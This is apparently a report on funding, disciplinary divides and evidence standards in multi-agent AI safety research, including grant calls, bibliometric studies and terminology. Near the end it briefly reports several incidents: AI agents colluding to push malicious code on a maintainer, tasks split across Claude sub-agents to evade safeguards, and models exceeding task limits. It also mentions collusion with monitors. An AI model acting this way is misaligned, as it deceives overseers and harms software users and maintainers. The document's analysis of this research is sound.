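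UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. The £27 million fund averages around £450,000 per project. Recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two leading theorists of information and incentives. One of their subjects is "memory design". Developers can build an AI system to forget things, which may offer ways of influencing its behaviour that employers and regulators have never had with people.

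Bergemann and Morris might not have worked on AI alignment at all without the fund, so this is perhaps its clearest success so far in attracting senior people from another discipline. However, the grants date from February 2026 and the research has only just begun. Many of the projects concern single systems rather than interactions between agents. For example, AISI also highlights a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, which aims to make the outcome of training more predictable.

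The fund's future is less certain. In February, the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who moved into the field for one grant may need another to stay in it.

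### The $10 million call

Most of this money was for alignment in general. The largest funding call specifically about interactions between different owners' agents came on 11 June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The other funders are the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The funders divided the work into four clusters.

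| Cluster | Examples of what the funders want |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable environments in which many agents interact for long periods, with tools, memory and limited budgets |
| The science of agent networks | Ways to predict how a group's abilities and failures change with its size, its members and the links between them |
| Strengthening agent infrastructure | Tests and improvements of the systems that handle agents' identities, reputations and commitments |
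| Multi-agent oversight and control | Methods to detect collusion, trace a failure to its source and stabilise a group that is getting out of control |

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners put testbeds first because they think the lack of good ones is delaying all the other work. A testbed with thousands of agents running on the best models would be very expensive, and one built from small, cheap models might not behave like real systems of agents. The funders suggest training small models to imitate large ones, and they want applicants to establish the real conditions under which a simulation's results can be trusted. Few experiments on agents have done that so far.

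The funders prefer improving existing infrastructure to inventing replacements, for an economic reason. A protocol that lets agents exchange messages becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so a safer alternative released later may attract no users. Companies are choosing these protocols now, mostly for convenience, and any weaknesses could stay in place for years.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million if the project was more ambitious or collaborative. Projects in either tier could last one or two years. The call's $10 million would pay for ten projects at the maximum size or 33 at the top of the lower tier, so it will support a few dozen groups at most.

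The Cooperative AI Foundation lists eight considerations for choosing between proposals:

- how well the proposal fits the research agenda
- its scientific quality
- its potential impact
- whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway
- whether the plan is feasible
- the team's expertise
- the cost
- any further conditions set by the particular funder

None of the funders' criteria concerns the mix of disciplines. Under expertise, the funders look for "relevant technical expertise", enough capacity and enough time. They welcome teams from several institutions but don't require them, and such teams may still contain only computer scientists.

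The funders also give priority to proposals that cover fewer of the four clusters in greater depth. Interdisciplinary teams can still meet this priority. For example, an economist and a security engineer could study how fake identities undermine a reputation system, a topic that falls within one cluster but needs both disciplines.

The list of excluded topics probably has more influence on who applies. The funders will not pay for conceptual, philosophical or policy work without a technical element or a plausible route to one. They exclude work on simple repeated games and auctions unless the applicants have a credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and long-term memory. They also reject proposals that apply a familiar solution, such as a reputation system designed for people, without addressing how AI agents differ, including that they can be copied and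 act at machine speed.

That last exclusion is a good rule because it makes applicants address the weakest point in the case for using other disciplines, which is whether knowledge about people and firms carries over to AI agents. The exclusion of simple games is harder to judge. It will keep out many results that nobody could apply, but it might also have kept out Tennenholtz's paper on programs that read each other's code. That paper began with very simple games, and the funders cite it in their own agenda.

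Psychologists may find the least to apply for. Some of the questions suit them, such as how easily agents can be manipulated and how to make a large population of agents understandable to a human overseer. But none of the four clusters covers how people behave when they delegate to agents, although the experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegation itself can increase cheating. The funders describe their questions as guidance and accept other proposals that advance the same goals, so a psychologist could have argued for a project on delegation.

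The way a university catalogues a funding call can also affect who hears about it. In *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), the research office of the Technion, a university in Israel, listed the call under a single field, "Exact sciences". An economist or psychologist there who searched by their own field would not have found it. Other universities may have done better, but when a call's title names no disciplines, administrators have to decide which fields to list it under.

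Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. As of early October, they do not appear to have done so. The list of recipients will show more reliably than the wording of the call whether the money reaches people outside computer science.

### Other sources of money

ARIA has a much larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, with a budget of nearly £50 million. It is meant to let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, online and in the physical world. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams that build tools. One group at Cambridge is working on cryptographic infrastructure, another at Cambridge on hiding identifying marks in robots' movements, and one at Edinburgh on the security of the protocols agents use. Two further teams work on theory, starting from cryptography and computational complexity.

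ARIA requires the results to be open-source by default, and it plans to have the finished tools and agents compete in an arena where others attack them. The arena addresses a common weakness in security research, where the people who build a defence often also choose the attacks they test it on. The programme has concentrated on a few technical fields. An agent that passes every check the teams invent could still join a cartel, but none of the listed projects is mainly about incentives. ARIA awards new grants every quarter, so that may change.

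The *Request for Proposals* from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, is broader. It uses the heading "multi-agent security" for work on collusion and manipulation, agents that negotiate deals, and AI tools that help groups of people make decisions. The $10 million call does not cover such tools for human cooperation. The institute also wants to improve norms, laws and institutions, and it favours prototypes that people can try out over pure theory. It accepts applications from individuals and companies as well as universities, and its typical grants start at $10,000. That makes it a more realistic option for someone who wants to test an idea before finding partners in another field.

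| Programme | Money | Main fields | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 multi-agent call | Up to $10 million | Machine learning, security, game theory and mechanism design for current agents | Closed in August 2026 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Mathematics, computer science, economics, cognitive science | Closed; no similar round expected in 2026 |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Cryptography, security, robotics | Open, with awards every quarter |
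| Foresight Institute | $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, apparently for all its areas | Negotiation, collusion, group decisions | Quarterly deadlines, as of late 2025 |

The total of the second column would overstate the funding available for multi-agent safety. Only part of the Alignment Project and of the Foresight Institute's budget goes to this work, and ARIA contributes to both of the first two programmes.

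AI companies also pay for some research through the AI Safety Fund, which they set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023 and which has over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents, a question familiar to researchers who study how communities enforce norms. Several other projects test what a single agent can do, for instance in hacking. Universities sometimes fund small first attempts themselves. Boston College's *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe* describes a project in which AI advisers debate in front of a less expert decision maker, and the researchers look for incentives that stop the advisers from colluding.

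Funders can attract many economists by designing a programme for them. According to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), more than 300 people applied to Schmidt Sciences for grants of up to $200,000 to study how AI affects work. Schmidt Sciences chose 19, with help from economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Labour economists already knew how to study jobs, and they could expect people from their own discipline to judge their proposals. Most of them would have neither advantage if they proposed to study bargaining between language models. Still, the number of applications suggests that the shortage of economists in multi-agent safety is due more to how funders present the problems than to a lack of interest in AI.

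### Students, research groups and jobs

Grants mostly go to people who already have a research career, so the Cooperative AI Foundation also runs a fellowship for doctoral students, now in its third round. The *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and access to the foundation's events and network. Unlike some earlier support, it does not include tuition or a living stipend.

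Students in any department of any accredited university can apply, so the fellowship is open to economists and psychologists. It best suits students whose departments already fund them. An economics student with a stipend could use the $7,000 to run experiments on language models and meet computer scientists. But a student whose department won't fund the work because it considers the subject outside its field would still need money to live on. The fellowship lasts a year and recipients can apply to extend it, while a doctorate usually takes at least three years.

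The foundation judges a proposal by its importance, its feasibility, the chance that someone else would do the work anyway, and the risk of harm. It considers failures between agents with different goals the most important, so it is much less likely to fund a proposal about agents that share a goal. That fits the view of Hammond and colleagues that miscoordination should become rarer as agents improve. But agents with one principal are the most common kind today, and students who want to study them may have to seek funding elsewhere.

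The foundation also runs a week-long summer school, where students from computer science and fields such as economics and sociology take the same introductory courses. A week is too short to learn another discipline, but students may meet future co-authors there.

University groups can continue a line of research after a single project ends. EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* describes one such programme at the University of Toronto, which produced GT-HarmBench. In GovSim, an earlier study from the group, agents play villagers who share a limited resource. Each month they decide how much to take, then discuss and reflect on the result. Most models available in 2024 used up the resource, and the survival rate stayed below 54%, although agents that reasoned about morality did significantly better. A later study found that models trained to reason at length contributed less to shared goods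 than ordinary models.

GovSim is about the commons, a classic subject in economics, and one of its lead authors, Max Kleiman-Weiner, is a cognitive scientist. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave him $293,574 to keep working on environments like GovSim's and study how norms emerge in them. The group's papers have appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, such as NeurIPS and EMNLP. Economists and psychologists usually look for new work in their own journals, so many of those who know most about commons problems may never have seen these papers.

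AI companies and public institutes can employ specialists directly, which gives the specialists access to unreleased models and to colleagues who understand those models. Irving is now chief scientist at AISI, where the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield has also led research. Askell, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic and works on the character of its models. OpenAI appointed its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024. The economists at these companies have published mostly on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, so a company that employs economists may not have any studying how agents behave towards each other. Microsoft Research's simulated market, to which an economist contributed, is a rare published example of such work from inside a company.

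## What makes work across these disciplines difficult

Even when grants or jobs put an economist and a security engineer on the same team, they may misunderstand each other or disagree about what would settle a question. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe research on multi-agent security as fragmented across at least seven fields, from game theory to technical AI governance, and point out gaps in several of them. Game theorists have studied equilibria but say less about agents far from one. Cryptographers can let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private data, but nobody knows what trade-offs such protection would involve among agents that talk freely in ordinary language. AI security researchers mostly study attacks on a single model.

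The list is plausible, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues don't support it with counts of papers, citations or collaborations. They are also arguing for a new field, which gives them a reason to look for gaps. Some of the gaps they list are problems that no field has solved, whereas fragmentation does harm when one field keeps working on a problem without knowing that another has solved it.

### Old solutions that new researchers miss

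In the position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues argue that much recent work on teams of language models borrows the vocabulary of older multi-agent research but ignores its principles.

One of its examples is an agent that sends data at irregular intervals to another agent, which processes it. If new data arrives before the receiver has finished with the last batch, something may go wrong. The standard solutions are to store the new data until the receiver is ready or to tell the sender to wait, and researchers have studied such systems since the 1990s. Many teams of language models never face the problem because their agents take turns in a fixed order. But agents with different owners won't take turns, so developers who don't know the older work may have to solve the problem again.

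La Malfa and colleagues support their argument with small surveys. They examined about 110 papers on testing teams of language models and found that the vast majority described the agents' surroundings only in text. They found 22 works on agents that act without waiting for each other, compared with more than 1,400 papers in a public list on language-model agents. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few included a way to measure it.

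These numbers describe what recent papers do and don't measure how much their authors have read. La Malfa and colleagues did not count how often the papers cite older multi-agent research, which would have tested their main claim more directly. Several of these researchers, including Michael Wooldridge, helped build the older field, so they know it well but also have an interest in other people using it.

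Researchers who know the older work may also have good reasons not to use all of it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) keeps the older field's names for the parts of a system but not its theorems. It argues that the older theory was about whether agents are rational, whereas we can only measure how a language-model agent behaves when it runs.

Some developers would also object that they don't need the older theory because a simple program that hands out the tasks is enough. La Malfa and colleagues discuss this objection, which is convincing when one company runs all the agents. It is less convincing in a multi-principal setting, where one firm has little reason to let another firm's program direct its agents.

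### What the publication records show

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publication records, offer firmer numbers, but mostly about related questions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers matched keywords from both fields, and 83.1% of co-authorship collaborations stayed within one field.

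This figure probably overstates the separation. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both subjects, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

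(277 + 214)/(277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

The numbers match exactly if there are only two groups of authors. The calculation therefore appears to leave out the people most likely to connect the fields, unless Roytburg and Miller assigned each of them to one group.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are further apart in their collaborations than chance would explain. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

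They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields. When the field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors and has little to do with the divide between the fields.

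The study does not examine multi-agent safety separately. It also doesn't cover economics or psychology journals, so it can't show how often computer scientists work with researchers who publish in them.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, including 45 on multi-agent safety and 657 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each paper could have only one topic, so a paper on an AI system colluding with its monitor might count as oversight instead of multi-agent safety. Multi-agent safety is a small subject at these conferences, but the count doesn't measure whether its researchers come from several disciplines.

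In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none on multi-agent safety. They warned that this result understated the companies' work because their search had missed relevant DeepMind papers, including one on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, reported that the data also missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers. DeepMind has since become more visibly involved in multi-agent safety as a funder of the 2026 call.

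None of these studies tests whether multi-agent safety is fragmented. Someone could test this by recording which disciplines the 45 papers' authors and references come from.

### One word with several meanings

Even researchers who read each other's work can misunderstand it, because they use the same words differently. In older multi-agent research, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and deals with other agents that have their own goals. In economics, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, or anyone who makes decisions. Many software developers call any language model that uses tools an agent.

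Disciplines define "multi-agent system" differently, which affects what a result means. Suppose a firm asks five copies of a model the same question and takes the majority answer. Its developers may call this a multi-agent system. La Malfa and colleagues would call it an ensemble, a way of combining independent answers, and a game theorist would not consider it a game, because no copy considers what the others might do. If the firm reports that its multi-agent system makes fewer mistakes than one agent, we can't conclude anything from this about agents that negotiate for different owners.

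The word "cooperation" causes similar trouble. La Malfa and colleagues point out in their conference slides that cooperation between language-model agents is often scripted. An agent that passes on its work because a coordinating program told it to may count as cooperative, although it had no other option. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means giving up something the agent could have gained by defecting. A test of scripted agents can't show what they would do if they could gain by defecting. Economists, meanwhile, usually treat cooperation between competing sellers as a problem.

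In game theory, a rational player chooses the best action given its beliefs, however hard that action is to work out. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a different definition, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, that counts the computing an agent uses against its payoff. Suppose a quick rule earns an agent 10, and a careful calculation earns 12 but uses computing worth 3, leaving 9. An agent that follows the quick rule is then rational by Halpern and Pass's definition but not by the usual one. A psychologist may instead ask whether the agent's choices are consistent, for instance when the options come in a different order. Calling a model irrational could therefore mean any of several things.

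It is also easy to misuse a term from another field. In the introductory talk *Conflict and Cooperation*, Smith (2023) told the audience that the subject is interdisciplinary, "but I am a computer scientist". One slide defines "Pareto equilibrium" as a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, which is very different from equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium is also the only inefficient outcome.

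La Malfa and colleagues criticize borrowed vocabulary but misuse a borrowed term themselves. They call a warning a "perlocutionary" act and cite the philosopher J. L. Austin. For Austin, warning someone is an illocutionary act, which is something a speaker does in speaking. "Perlocutionary" refers to the effect on the listener, such as alarm.

### What counts as evidence

Disciplines also differ in what they accept as proof. Suppose three researchers study whether shopping agents keep their customers' budgets secret. A theorist proves that no agent can gain by revealing the budget. A psychologist preregisters an experiment with 1,000 conversations and finds that agents reveal it in four of them. A security researcher finds a message that makes the agents reveal it every time.

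All three studies could be right, because the theorem is about agents that act in their customers' interests, the experiment is about ordinary sellers, and the attack involves a hostile seller. But a reader who saw only one of the studies could badly misjudge how safe the agents are.

The disciplines disagree most directly over trying many prompts and reporting the one that works. Psychologists consider this a serious fault because it makes false positives likely. If each of 50 prompts has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Security researchers normally work this way because attackers also try many prompts until one works.

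Researchers can satisfy both positions by searching for an attack however they like, then testing it on cases they didn't use in the search. An attack that worked only by luck will usually fail on the new cases. The study of hostile instructions in shared documents used this method. A reviewer who knows only one discipline's rules might still reject such a paper because of the search, or accept one that skipped the test on new cases.

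Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn by observing agents. La Malfa and colleagues say that traditional multi-agent research insists on clearly defined environments, measurable goals and formal checks, while most papers on emergent behaviour in language models just describe interesting behaviour. They acknowledge the counterargument that biologists and economists also study flocks of birds and market crashes by observing them. Observation is a good way to discover a new behaviour but a poor way to show that interaction caused it, which is why Ashery and colleagues also measured what their agents did alone.

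Roytburg and Miller see a similar divide between safety researchers, who attack models to find dangerous failures, and ethics researchers, who examine how systems treat different groups of people. They suggest shared tests and review panels with members from both sides. But a mixed panel could make things worse if each member demanded the kind of evidence usual in their own field, because few papers can offer a theorem, a preregistered experiment and a working attack. It would be fairer to judge a paper on the evidence for its particular claim, whether that is that something follows from its assumptions, happens at a certain rate, or can happen at all.

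### Slow journals and fast-changing models

Economists and psychologists build their careers mainly on journal articles, which can take years to appear. The study of German petrol stations, for example, was drafted in 2020 and took four years to reach a journal. Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, which are much faster. The paper by La Malfa and colleagues went online in May 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS the same year.

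An economist who tests a current model may find that its developer has replaced it before the journal's reviewers reply. She could submit to a machine-learning conference instead, but her department may give her little credit for it. Journal review is slower, but it gives reviewers time to ask for further checks and authors time to make them.

The delay matters less for a theorem about auctions than for a measurement of how often agents collude, which may become outdated when a company releases a new model. Researchers could therefore publish the theory and experimental design in a journal, then repeat the measurements whenever an important new model appears. Fish and colleagues did something like this when they repeated their main pricing experiments with GPT-5.2. But the repeats need funding, and researchers usually get less credit for repeating an experiment than for inventing one.

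### Do interdisciplinary researchers pay a price?

The broader evidence on how interdisciplinary research fares is not about AI safety. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined 18,476 proposals to an Australian research funder over five years. They measured how many fields each proposal combined and how far apart those fields were. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after they accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

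Working across disciplines may also put researchers at a disadvantage after they get funding. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017) studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. Scientists whose work spanned more distant disciplines published fewer papers, but other researchers cited those papers more. The lower output could be due to the difficulty of the work, problems in peer review, or both.

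Interdisciplinary researchers' disadvantage may not last. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) analysed 44,419 British research grants and matched researchers whose grants spanned several disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers produced publications with less impact in the short run, but won more grants and more money over time.

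All three studies are observational, so differences between the people or projects may explain part of the results. An interdisciplinary proposal could fail because reviewers misjudge it, or because the applicants know one of the fields less well. The British study includes only people who had won grants, so it doesn't cover those who gave up after a rejection.

The Australian result probably applies least well to multi-agent safety. That programme funded almost every kind of research, whereas the 2026 call covered a single subject and its reviewers presumably expected some unfamiliar combinations. The lower output that Leahey and colleagues found seems more likely to apply, because an economist and a computer scientist still have to learn each other's methods. A year's delay also does more harm when the models change every few months. More citations would only partly make up for this, since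 they measure attention, not whether a finding is correct or makes anyone safer.

A student or postdoctoral researcher on a one-year grant often can't wait for the long-term advantage found in the British data. Longer grants would help, and so would departments that gave credit for work published in another discipline's journals or conferences.

### Should researchers align single agents first?

Given these difficulties, some people would rather concentrate on single agents. It seems sensible to solve deception first, because an agent that deceives its own principal can't be trusted in any market, however well economists design the rules. Progress on single agents can also improve groups. When Shen and colleagues moved from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, most of the ethics gap between organisations and single agents on the consultancy tasks disappeared.

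Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, replies in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety in single agents often does not carry over to groups. Anderson cites three recent incidents, one of which is the attack on Hugging Face. In another, agents from Anthropic coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group split a cyber campaign among several Claude sub-agents to get around Claude's safeguards.

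The hacking campaign supports Anderson's argument best, because each piece of a divided task can look harmless. The Hugging Face attack supports both sides, because the agents recruited each other, but OpenAI had also rewarded some models in training for exceeding a task's limits, and developers can fix that fault one model at a time.

Even someone who thinks single agents deserve most of the effort could conclude that the next grant would achieve more in multi-agent work. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have weaker reasons to work on interactions, because a company is less likely to be blamed when its system fails together with other companies' systems. Single-agent research also gets far more attention, if conference papers are a guide. And aligning each agent perfectly with its own principal would still leave the prisoner's dilemma unsolved.

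### Would specialists do better on their own?

Another objection is that difficult problems need people who have spent years on them, and that mixed teams spend too much time explaining the basics to each other. The funders of the 2026 call also prefer depth, at least across their own research topics. Carroll's result on contracts and Tennenholtz's on programs that read each other both came from deep work on a narrow question. So did the discovery that pricing programs respond to a forced price rise much as they do to a price cut, which someone new to the subject would probably not have thought to test.

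Specialists can know their field well and still not notice that they have chosen the wrong question. An expert on price competition could spend years refining a model of a market in which the shopping agents simply accept the first offer. One conversation with someone who had tested whether the order of offers affects the agents' choices might prevent that. A specialist could get much of the benefit of a mixed team by showing the design to one outsider before the experiment and the conclusions to another afterwards. This would take a few days and avoid most of the delays of a joint project. It works less well when the research needs two kinds of skill throughout, as when an experiment involves testing people and building new agents at the same time.

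Machine-learning researchers might not need even that much help if they can learn the other disciplines' tools themselves. Many already have, especially in game theory, and AI assistants make it easier. An assistant could be particularly useful when a researcher doesn't know the right term to search for. For example, an engineer could describe two agents that keep overwriting each other's data, ask which field studies this, and find decades of research on concurrent systems within a minute.

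Researchers working outside their own field can struggle to tell which advice matters. The donor-game experiment had no comparison group without selection, which a biologist might have asked for at once. An AI assistant asked to criticise the design might have suggested one too, perhaps along with a dozen less important changes, and someone without training in biology could easily have picked the wrong ones. The assistant may also have learned the field's terms from papers that misuse them.

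Researchers could test how well an AI assistant replaces a specialist. They could plant mistakes, such as a missing comparison group or options that always come in the same order, in experimental designs and ask machine-learning researchers to find them. Some would work alone, some with an AI assistant, and some with a psychologist or an economist. If the group with the assistant found as many of the serious mistakes as the group with a specialist, and raised no more false alarms, there would be much less reason to pay for mixed teams at the design stage.
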